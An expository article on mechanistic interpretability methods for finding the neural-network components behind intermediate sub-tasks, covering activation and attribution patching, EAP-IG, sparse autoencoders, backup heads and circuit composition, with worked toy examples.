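# Finding the components that carry out intermediate sub-tasks in a neural network when their correct outputs are unknown

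## Sub-tasks, components and interventions

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that control these operations. It adjusts them over many examples until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones, but leaves no record of how the finished network gets from input to output. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reconstruct this process from the network's internals. Much of this work is finding which parts of a network carry out which step. Researchers can use a known correct answer to find the parts that carry out the last step, but they usually have no such answer for the intermediate steps, so finding the parts responsible for those is a separate problem.

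### Networks and transformers

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, describe a deep network as a directed acyclic graph, in which nodes take in inputs, perform operations or produce outputs, and the arrows between them only run forward. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can single out and intervene on, from a single activation to a whole layer. It can also be a piece of the weights.

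Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in a way that much later research has adopted. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Each token position then has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

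A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The attention part consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between token positions. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, a head adds $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$ to the stream at position $i$. $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and the weights $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information the head reads and in what form it writes that information to the stream. The MLP transforms each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for every token that could come next, and the model converts these scores into probabilities.

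### Sub-tasks and intermediate variables

A network that receives three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs (a + b) × c should return 20 for 2, 3 and 4. It could add 2 and 3, then multiply the sum, 5, by 4. If the network does this, the addition is a sub-task, a step on the way to the final output. The sum a + b is an intermediate variable, the quantity that the sub-task computes and later parts of the network use.

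The training data for this network contain triples of numbers and the product (a + b) × c, but not the sum a + b. Training therefore penalises a wrong product but not a wrong or missing sum. The network could instead compute a × c and b × c and add them, or memorise the answers if the numbers are small enough. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that infinitely many algorithms solve any input-output task, since one can always add useless steps.

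A sub-task has no ground-truth output in the sense that no label shows what the network itself computes. A label is the value a variable should have on a given input, worked out outside the network. For example, a researcher can work out that 2 + 3 = 5 and label the example with 5. But that label reflects the researcher's idea of how to do the task, and isn't evidence that anything in the network equals 5. Even if something does, the label doesn't show which component holds the value, or whether it takes the form of one large activation or a pattern across a thousand small ones.

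Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, looked for intermediate results in LLaMA 3.2-3B. They gave the model 8,547 arithmetic expressions with three operands, such as "2 + 3 * 3 =", and kept the 4,401 that it answered correctly. They then used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to the residual stream at an earlier layer. In 2,799 of the 4,401 cases (63.6%), the intermediate result became the top token somewhere between layers 16 and 27, and only after an MLP.

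That is decent evidence that the value is often present, but 1,602 correct answers showed no such sign. The logit lens cannot distinguish a skipped step from one whose result the unembedding matrix does not pick up. The researchers could count hits only because they knew which number to look for. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) has a similar result for two-step tasks such as finding a word's antonym and translating it into Spanish. Many correct answers had no detectable trace of the intermediate variable, and the strength of the trace correlated only weakly with accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22).

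### Ablation, patching and the indirect effect

Reading a network's activations can show at best that a value is present. To learn whether the network uses that value, researchers change something inside the network and see whether the output changes.

Ablation, the bluntest intervention, removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on some other input. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues zeroed the output of the attention heads one layer at a time. The model got 95.7% of the expressions wrong without attention in the first layer, and 42.2% wrong without it in the second. This doesn't show that the first layer does the arithmetic, because a model that can't bring its operands together will fail whatever its later layers do. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) warns that ablating with zeros or noise can push a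 model into states that never occur in normal use, which undermines conclusions about what the component does.

Activation patching is more precise. It needs a counterfactual pair, two inputs that differ in one chosen respect. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the second, which it completes with "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing one activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carries information that separates the two cases. If nothing changes, the information is elsewhere, or other components compensate for the replacement.

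The size of the shift is the indirect effect, a measure from the statistics of cause and effect. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write it as

$$IE(m; x; z, z_1, z_2) = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

where $x$ is the input, $z$ is the component under test, $z_1$ is the value it naturally takes on $x$, and $z_2$ is the replacement. The metric $m$ is some number read off the output, and "do" marks a value that the researcher has forced. Suppose $m$ is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". If it stands at 6 in the normal run and at −4 after the patch, the indirect effect is 10. Researchers usually average over many inputs. The literature also has the names causal tracing and interchange intervention for what is, according to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), the same computation.

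With a well-chosen pair, patching can even say something about the hidden sum. Run the arithmetic network on (2 + 3) × 4, and take the replacement values from a run on (1 + 7) × 5. The new output depends on what the replaced component carries:

| Replaced component carries | Output after the patch |
|---|---|
| nothing relevant | 20 |
| a | (1 + 3) × 4 = 16 |
| b | (2 + 7) × 4 = 36 |
| c | (2 + 3) × 5 = 25 |
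| a + b | 8 × 4 = 32 |
| the final product | 40 |

An output of 32 is consistent with the hypothesis that the component holds a + b, but it doesn't prove it, because a component that holds a and b separately would also give 32. We can also interpret the output this way only if we have already thought of a + b as a possibility.

Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers X, Y and Z, and tested whether it computes X + Y first. They could find each number separately up to layer 4, and only the total remained at layer 11. In the layers between, patching the supposed X + Y gave the predicted answer for some inputs but not others, so the question had no clear yes-or-no answer even for a small model and a trivial task.

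### Why single neurons are poor units

All of this requires choosing a type of component. Whole layers are few and easy to test, but each does many things at once. Mueller and colleagues recommend them mainly as a starting point for finer-grained work. Attention heads are also easy to list, but nearly all have several functions. When a researcher ablates one head, others sometimes compensate.

A neuron is a single coordinate of an activation vector. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so they can be a poor choice of smallest unit even though they seem the natural one. One neuron might be active for capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, and no single description would fit it.

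The leading explanation for why single neurons often respond to several features is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed the idea in very small networks. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations that stands for one property of the input or the computation. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are far apart. A plane, for example, can fit three directions at 120 degrees. Each has an overlap of −0.5 with the other two, so when one feature is active, the other two appear weakly negative. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at the same time. Suppose the plane's horizontal and vertical axes are two neurons, and one feature lies along the horizontal axis. The horizontal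 neuron then changes with all three features and the vertical neuron with two, so neither neuron represents a single feature.

However, polysemanticity can occur without superposition. Even a network with few features can represent them along directions that don't align with its neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the coordinate axes supplied by the architecture need not match the feature directions that training produces. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats the two phenomena as related but distinct. In the residual stream, the axes have no special status. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, together with every weight matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behaviour.

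Directions are a better unit, then, but there are infinitely many of them and no one can test them all. A sparse autoencoder is a way to get a finite list. It is a small two-layer network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study, without labels. In a common form, its first layer turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of non-negative numbers $f$, and its second layer produces a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as a weighted sum of learned directions, with the entries of $f$ as weights. Training minimises

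$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most entries of $f$ at zero. Each learned direction is a candidate feature. A transcoder has the same design but learns to produce a layer's output from that layer's input, so it can replace the layer.

The reconstructions are far from perfect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million learned directions into GPT-4. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The directions also vary with the autoencoder's training data. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers use reconstruction error as a substitute for checking the directions against them.

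### Starting from a variable or from the parts

Two surveys sort the available searches in much the same way. Sharkey and colleagues separate work that "identifies network components for given roles" from work that "identifies the roles of network components". Mueller and colleagues separate supervised searches, which need a hypothesis or labels, from unsupervised ones, which need neither at the start.

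A researcher who starts from a role proposes a variable, say a + b, and looks for the components that carry it. The simplest tool is a probe, a small model that learns to predict the variable's value from the network's activations. Researchers can use probes to find only variables they have already thought of and can define well enough to label. Probes also detect correlation, so a successful probe may have found information that the network never uses.

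Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, shows that both a probe's failure and its success can mislead. He made sets of ten prompts that differed only in one digit of a word problem. After he removed what each set had in common, a probe could read that digit at the last prompt token with an average accuracy between 0.79 and 0.88 in three of his four models, against 0.10 for guessing. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, reached 0.52 at best, even after some 45,000 training questions, and its failure would have suggested that the digit was not there. Information about every token he varied was also present at that position, including a colour word in an irrelevant sentence, so a probe that seems to read a + b may instead be reading a and b.

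Patching-based searches do better on this point, because they keep only components that change the output in the way the hypothesis predicts, but they cannot supply the hypothesis. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) acknowledges that one must often hypothesise the variable before searching for it. The hypothesis can be wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. Mueller and colleagues recall a network trained on the board game Othello, in which researchers first looked for a representation of black and white pieces. Later work found that the network represents them as "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces", so the representation of each colour switches every turn.

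Starting from the network's parts lets researchers postpone guessing what the sub-tasks are. Sharkey and colleagues describe three stages: split the network into pieces, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, then form a hypothesis about what each piece does, then test it. This can in principle reveal a step that no human would have proposed. They mention a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (adding as on a clock face) using a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. But if one of ten thousand directions in the arithmetic network tracks a + b, somebody still has to notice, and the usual method of inspecting the inputs on which a direction is most active tends to produce plausible stories even for directions picked at random.

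In practice many studies combine the two. In circuit discovery, researchers choose a task, split the model into heads and MLPs or into learned features, and patch these one by one to see which matter. The components that matter, with the connections between them, form a circuit. Its faithfulness is how closely the circuit, run alone, reproduces the full network's behaviour. Researchers select components by attribution, a score for how much each one contributed to a chosen number, the target. Exact patching is slow in large models, so many studies estimate these scores from gradients. The target is nearly always a property of the final output, such as the logit of the correct answer. For an intermediate step, such as the sum in (a + b) × c, nobody knows in advance which number inside the network to use as the target instead.

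## What a known output gives to attribution, and what is missing inside the network

Researchers who study classifiers also take their target from the known answer. According to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), they usually pick the output neuron of the correct class and work out how much each input feature contributed to it.

Researchers also use the known answer to choose the dataset, the metric and the replacement activations. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers begin a circuit study by choosing a dataset that elicits the behaviour and a metric that measures it. In one of their examples, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. The metric is the probability of the valid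 numbers minus the probability of the others. The replacement activations come from sentences whose start year ends in 01, a year that rules out almost no completions.

Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the patching. It treats attention heads and MLPs as nodes and the connections between them as edges. Starting at the output node, it overwrites each incoming edge with the value from the other sentence. If this moves the predictions away from the full network's by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. It then works back through the earlier nodes in the same way. On the year task it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found.

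The drawback is that patching requires many runs of the network, on the order of *nk* for *k* components and *n* prompts, according to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025). GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so testing each one on 1,000 prompt pairs would take about 32 million runs, and current models are typically much larger.

### From patching to one backward pass

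Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces most of these runs with an estimate. Let $m(z)$ be the target as a function of one component's activation $z$, while everything after that component recomputes as usual. The component's original activation is $z_1$ and the patched one is $z_2$. Activation patching measures $m(z_2) - m(z_1)$, which is the indirect effect with its sign reversed. If $m$ were a straight line, its slope at $z_1$ would be enough to predict that difference. Attribution patching treats it as one:

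$$m(z_2) \approx m(z_1) + (z_2 - z_1)\cdot\nabla m(z_1)$$

The attribution score is the last term, which multiplies the gradient of the target by the patched activation minus the original activation. When the activation is a list of numbers, the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

The chain rule lets one backward pass compute the gradients for all components. The computation starts at the target, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1. It then steps back one layer at a time, multiplying the current gradient by the rate at which the later layer responds to the earlier one. This produces the gradient at every activation on the way to the input, so no component needs a separate pass. Training uses the same procedure, with the prediction error as the target. Two forward passes, one per prompt, supply $z_1$ and $z_2$ for every component. *Attribution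 Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) could therefore score every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass. For 1,000 prompt pairs, that is 3,000 passes instead of 32 million.

But this saving holds for one target at a time, because each backward pass gives the derivatives of only one number with respect to everything before it.

A network with two hidden neurons is small enough to do by hand. Suppose it computes (a + b) × c as follows:

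$$u = a+b+c,\qquad v = a+b-c,\qquad y = \frac{u^2 - v^2}{4} = (a+b)\,c$$

With a = 1, b = 2 and c = 2, we get u = 5, v = 1 and y = 6. Changing a to 3 gives u = 7, v = 3 and y = 10. The gradient of y is u/2 with respect to u and −v/2 with respect to v, so the gradients at the original input are 2.5 and −0.5.

| Neuron | Change | Gradient | Attribution score | Effect of patching it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
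| u | 5 → 7 | 2.5 | +5 | +6 |
| v | 1 → 3 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |
| Sum | | | +4 | +4 |

The scores add up to 4, the true change in y. Each score is off by 1 because y depends on the squares of u and v, and the slope at one point doesn't account for curvature. The two errors happen to cancel in this example.

### Edges and integrated gradients

Syed and colleagues applied the score to edges and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). Because the residual stream adds up the outputs of earlier nodes, replacing what node p sends to node q changes q's input by exactly the change in p's output. The edge's score is that change times the gradient at q's input, and the edges with the largest absolute scores form the circuit. They compared the results with circuits that earlier researchers had mostly found by hand for three tasks. EAP did better than ACDC on two of the tasks and worse than one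 version of ACDC on the third. This was surprising because EAP only approximates the effect that ACDC measures exactly.

EAP has trouble when the gradient at the starting point is zero or close to it. A small change to a component may do nothing even though the full patch does a lot, and EAP then scores that component near zero. With some metrics, this happens to every edge in the network. For example, ACDC evaluates a circuit by how far its predicted probability distribution is from the full network's, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This metric is convenient because it can be computed from the network's own output, without knowing the correct answer. Before any patch, however, the two distributions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero, its gradient is zero, and every edge gets a score of zero. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using metrics that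 compare right and wrong answers, such as the logit difference.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, borrowed a remedy from older work on input features. Integrated gradients takes the gradient at several points between the two inputs and averages them. With $x$ and $x'$ as the token embeddings of the original and the corrupted prompt, the score of an edge from p to q becomes

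$$(z'_p - z_p)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_q\, m\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{K}(x - x')\right)$$

where $z_p$ and $z'_p$ are p's outputs on the two prompts and $\nabla_q$ is the gradient at q's input. The blended inputs correspond to no actual text, but a network will process any list of numbers. The combined method, EAP-IG, works with K = 5. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes each gradient at the middle of its step instead of the end, which makes the error shrink with 1/K² rather than 1/K. In the two-neuron network, five gradients at the ends of the steps give u a score of 5.8, and five at the midpoints give the exact 6.

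In 2024, Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. For each method, they built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 where needed. They replaced everything outside each circuit with activations from the corrupted prompt and measured how much task performance remained. On their scale, 1 is the full network's performance on the original prompts and 0 is its performance on the corrupted ones.

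| Task | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|
| Indirect object ("…John gave a bottle of milk to" → "Mary") | Exact patching soon passes 0.8; EAP and EAP-IG level off at 0.6 when scored by logit difference |
| Gendered pronoun after a profession | All pass 0.8; EAP and EAP-IG trail exact patching up to 500 edges |
| Valid end year | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Country of a capital city | EAP-IG leads EAP by 0.2 or more at every size |
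| Verb agreement with the subject | EAP circuits fail completely below 1,000 edges |
| Category of a word ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") | At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence reaches full faithfulness; EAP is halfway there |

On verb agreement, EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, without which little else works. EAP-IG scores correlated better with exact patching on every task, always above 0.8. But their errors weren't consistently smaller, and they didn't rank all the edges more accurately overall. They were better mainly at picking out the top 50 or so edges, which matter most. Hanna and colleagues also warn that the near-perfect result on word categories may be too good. Neither circuit based on exact patching did as well, so EAP-IG may have left out components that normally suppress the answer.

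### The sum that the scores do not show

The scores of +5 and −1 in the two-neuron network account for the whole change in y. Nothing in them points to the sum a + b, which went from 3 to 5. Neither neuron holds it. It lies along a direction across both,

$$s = \frac{u+v}{2} = a + b$$

while (u − v)/2 equals c, and y is the product of the two. Raising c from 2 to 3 instead, with a back at 1, gives u = 6, v = 0 and y = 9. The attribution scores are then +2.5 and +0.5, which again add up to the true change. Both neurons matter whether the sum changes or c does, so a researcher who looks only at which neurons matter to y will get the same answer in both cases. More accurate scores would not help. Exact patching gives +6 and −2 for the first change, and those numbers don't reveal the sum either.

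Now suppose someone tells us to use s as the target. Its gradient with respect to the inputs a, b and c is (1, 1, 0), so a single backward pass separates a and b, which are added, from c, which comes in afterwards. The gradient of y with respect to the same inputs is (2, 2, 3), which includes all three. The contributions of u and v also match the addition. When a rises by 2, each contributes +1 to s. When c rises by 1, u contributes +0.5 and v contributes −0.5, so s doesn't change.

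So the mathematics works as well inside the network as at its output. Sharkey and colleagues describe attribution methods as measuring the effect of upstream variables on downstream ones, and an internal component can be the downstream variable, but it is difficult to choose which component to use. Even in this network, one could object that the arithmetic is two squares and a subtraction, and that s is only one way of describing it.

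### What a sub-task lacks

A researcher who traces back from the final answer knows where to start, which direction encodes the result and what the correct value is. They also have a suitable counterfactual pair and a test of success. For an intermediate sub-task, they start with none of these.

A known output gives attribution a place to start, because the final answer appears after the last layer, usually at the last token. An intermediate result could appear at any layer and any token position. In a model with 12 layers, a sparse autoencoder with 10,000 features on each layer, and a prompt of 20 tokens, there are 12 × 10,000 × 20 = 2.4 million possible targets, and each needs its own backward pass. At 100 passes a second, one prompt would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, and 1,000 prompts would take about nine months. Skipping inactive features would greatly reduce this, since most of a sparse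 autoencoder's features are inactive on any given prompt. But the researcher would still have a separate attribution for each of the many active features, and no rule for telling which features belong to a step of the computation and which are by-products. The intermediate result also may not coincide with any one of the autoencoder's features, in which case none of these targets would be the right one.

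The unembedding matrix gives a direction for every output token, so we can look up which way the residual stream must move to favour "20" over "16". The intermediate layers have no equivalent table of directions. In the two-neuron network, a researcher who tries the neuron u as the target gets the input gradient (1, 1, 1) and concludes that the step involves c.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains why patching candidate directions until one changes the output as predicted can lead to a direction the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, g and h. On one input g is 1 and on another it is −1, but nothing later in the network depends on g. Later layers do depend on h, which is 0 on both inputs. Patching the whole layer from the second input into the first changes nothing. Patching only the diagonal direction between g and h moves the activation from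 (1, 0) to (0, −1), which changes the output. The diagonal therefore appears to carry the information that separates the inputs and to pass it on. But the patch has an effect only because the diagonal combines g, which differs between the inputs, with h, which affects the output. The network doesn't use the diagonal on either input.

Even if a + b is the right description of an intermediate step, its correct value inside the network is unknown, because the network could store a sum of 3 as 3, as −3 or as some multiple that later layers scale back. At the output, a component helps with the task if it raises the correct answer's logit and hurts if it lowers it. An increase in an internal feature can't be judged this way until someone knows what the feature represents. Correct answers also let researchers discard failures, as Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues did when they kept only the arithmetic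 expressions that their model got right. Researchers can't filter prompts by whether the network got an intermediate step right when they don't know the step's correct output.

To study a final answer, we can use any **counterfactual pair** of similar prompts with different answers. To isolate a sub-task, we have to choose the prompts based on what the sub-task computes. For example, swapping a and b changes both inputs but not their sum, so a component that carries only the sum should stay the same. In the two-neuron network, u and v both pass this test. But we would only think to swap a and b if we already suspected that the network adds them.

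The choice of pair matters a lot even when the output is known. Conmy and colleagues found that every search method they tested was very sensitive to the replacement activations. They ran ACDC on two small networks whose weights came from a known program. It did poorly on both when the replacement activations came from other inputs, but recovered the circuit perfectly when they were zeros.

A researcher can test a circuit for a final answer by running it alone and comparing its answer with the full network's. A circuit for a sub-task produces an internal activation, and there is nothing to compare that with. The researcher can still check whether the final answer stays the same, but a circuit that includes the wrong intermediate step may pass this check if it keeps enough of the network. The other common check is to compare the circuit with ones that people have already worked out. Syed and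 colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't work for tasks nobody understands yet, and that those circuits are themselves imperfect.

Researchers usually avoid these problems by choosing the task themselves. Sharkey and colleagues list this as a weakness of circuit discovery, along with a habit of choosing tasks that are easy to define and study. They suggest it might be worth learning how the network divides its work into tasks, instead of deciding this beforehand.

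### Errors in the scores themselves

Output attribution can be inaccurate even when the correct answer is known. Syed and colleagues plotted EAP scores against exact patching results for a small model that completes Python documentation. The fit was weak (R² = 0.27), and they concluded that EAP overstated effects about twofold.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced where the error comes from. With $\delta = z_2 - z_1$, it is

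$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta + \text{a smaller remainder}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the target curves as the activation changes. Most of that curvature arises in the layers after the component rather than at the component itself, so fixes that look only at the component miss it. Dividing the size of the first term by the size of the attribution score gives a warning sign. In the two-neuron network it comes to 0.2 for u and 1 for v, and indeed the score for v is only half the true effect.

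Zhang and Wang measured errors on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error of plain attribution patching ranged from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Adding the curvature term moved it up to 12th. This correction requires one more backward pass, and its benefit varies. On Llama-3.1-8B, a five-step version cut the error from 20% to 3.5% on the indirect-object task, but only from 53% to 49% on factual recall. On one task in a small Pythia model, a single-step correction more than doubled the error.

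*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) presents a method that uses less compute. It patches a sample of components exactly and shifts the remaining scores by the sample's median error, because many errors on a given prompt go in the same direction. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time for exact checks of the largest scores.

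Attention is a known problem for gradient-based attribution. When a head gives a token almost no attention, small changes hardly affect the attention weight, so the gradient is close to zero. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calculates that a small attention weight α becomes large only after the underlying score has risen by about log(1/α), which is 4.6 for a weight of 1%. This may matter less for ordinary patching than it seems, because patching a whole activation in the paper's experiments kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen.

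The reliability of the scores also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares exact and approximate patching in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one of them, π0.5, the exact and approximate effects were not significantly correlated (r = 0.089).

Researchers can measure these errors by running the exact patch. The corrections don't require the target to be the final answer, so they should also work when the target is an internal activation, once someone has chosen which one.

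### Backup components

Even exact patching can miss a component's contribution, because other components may compensate when a researcher disables it. Say a primary head adds 3 to the correct logit, and a backup head adds whatever is missing to reach 3. Normally the backup adds nothing. If we ablate the primary head, the backup adds 3 and the logit stays the same, so the primary head's measured effect is zero even though it normally adds the full 3.

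This happens in GPT-2 small. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", attention heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output, and backup name movers become active when researchers ablate those heads. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary patching gave the primary name movers an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74, which reverses their roles. The paper's remedy comes from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw seems to make no difference. Her throw does make a difference if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits.

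In a network, the equivalent is to hold later components, called witnesses, at the values they had before the intervention. In the made-up case of two heads, holding the backup at 0 gives the primary its full effect of 3. In GPT-2 small, with effects averaged over many choices of witnesses, the primaries' effect rose to 1.16 and the backups' effect fell to 0.60.

Trying every combination of heads and witnesses is impossible in a large model, so JuntaLearner, the search method that Vaidyanathan and colleagues published in October 2026, learns which combinations to try. Each attention head has an adjustable number that sets how likely the method is to select it. At each step, the method draws several sets of heads, patches all the heads in a set at once, and optionally pins some later heads. It then makes heads in the most influential sets more likely to be selected again. A set can include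 both a primary head and its backup, in which case neither can compensate for the other. The sets shrink over the course of the search, from 142 heads to 7 in Llama-3.1-8B, so that later rounds can distinguish individual heads.

They tested it on five tasks in each of three models. "Kill" is the share of task performance lost when the circuit is patched, and "net" is kill minus the average damage to the other tasks. All scores give extra weight to small circuits.

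| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

JuntaLearner clearly beats EAP-IG, but with one setting per model it is barely ahead of exact patching one head at a time. The tuned scores look better partly because they come from the best of dozens of settings, chosen by the same measure the table reports. Pinning witnesses fixed the ranking of the name movers but contributed little to these averages. None of the three standard settings uses it, and pinning every eligible head lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, though it improved the net score on Qwen3-1.7B. The gains seem to come mostly from patching heads in sets.

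Speed is a more solid advantage in large models. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, training JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes, while exact patching took 97. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was slower.

Backup components are an even bigger problem for sub-tasks. If ablating a component suspected of doing an addition leaves the final answer intact, that component may have had nothing to do with the addition, or another component may have redone it. JuntaLearner could help tell these cases apart only if a researcher could specify which outcome to measure. In all the main experiments, that outcome is the logit of the correct answer minus that of an incorrect one.

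## String edits and variable binding: sub-tasks located through the model's final answers

Researchers can locate the components that carry out a sub-task by studying the network's final answers. To find the components that add a and b, for example, they can prompt the network for a + b alone, which makes the sum the final answer and lets them use the methods for final answers. They can also keep the longer task and work out how its final answer should change when only the components that do the addition receive values from another prompt. Both approaches require a guess about what the sub-task is. The first also assumes that the network does the sub-task the same way inside a longer computation.

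### Ten string edits in one network

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols. An encoder reads the input, and a decoder writes the output token by token, using cross-attention to look up the encoder's results. Six of the ten operations act on one string:

| Operation | Result on A B C D |
|---|---|
| copy | A B C D |
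| echo | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | D C B A |
| swap | D B C A |
| shift | B C D A |

The other four take two strings and either join them in one of the two orders or delete one of them. The network learned all ten from about 83,000 examples, many of which nest one operation inside another.

To find a circuit for each operation, the researchers generated 20,000 examples that use only that operation. They then learned a mask $m$ with one entry for each output activation of every attention and MLP module. An entry of 1 keeps the activation and an entry of 0 replaces it with its average over the operation's examples. Training minimises

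$$\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\; y_m\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

where $y$ is the full network's predicted distribution, $y_m$ is the distribution with the mask applied, and CE is the cross-entropy between them, which is smallest when they agree. The second term penalises large circuits. Because a mask of zeros and ones has no gradient, each entry is a sigmoid function $\sigma(\beta s_i)$ of an adjustable number $s_i$, and $\beta$ grows during training until every entry is close to 0 or 1. The gradient scores of the previous section rate components separately, whereas this method adjusts the whole set together.

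The loss depends on the full network's own output, not on the correct answer. When an operation is posed on its own, that output is the result of the sub-task, so nobody has to guess where inside the network the result might be.

All ten circuits reproduce their own operations well, scoring at least 0.90 on a scale where 1 means the same predictions as the full network. But their size depends heavily on the penalty. With λ = 10⁻⁴, the circuit for repeat keeps 20% of the activations and scores 0.951. With a penalty a hundred times weaker, it keeps 65% and scores 0.994. Replacing activations with zeros instead of averages also produces noticeably different circuits, even where both versions are faithful. The circuit found for repeat therefore depends partly on the researcher's settings.

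Mondorf and colleagues next ran each circuit on the other operations. The echo, repeat and swap circuits can also copy, but the copy circuit can't do their tasks. On swap prompts, it continues to copy. It scores 0.64 over the whole output because copy and swap agree on every token except the first and last, but it scores only 0.01 on the tokens where the correct outputs differ. Some of this copying may come from outside the circuit, because the researchers hold the excluded activations at their averages over copy prompts, and those averages may themselves encode the instruction to copy.

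The circuits also share components. For most pairs, 20% to 30% of their combined activations are shared. Two random selections of 20% of the network would overlap by only about 11%, but the fair baseline is probably higher because any operation needs cross-attention to read the input. In the copy circuit, nearly all the surviving decoder activations are in cross-attention. Shared components are weak evidence of a shared sub-task, since even the reverse, swap and shift circuits, which overlap the most at 36% to 42%, perform poorly on each other's tasks.

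Combining circuits gives stranger results. The researchers took the union of two masks, with averages from the first circuit's operation for everything outside it, and measured how often the output was exactly right:

| Circuits combined | Task tested | First alone | Second alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat + reverse | echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| swap + repeat | reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
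| swap + repeat | repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| reverse + echo | echo | 0% | 93% | 6% |

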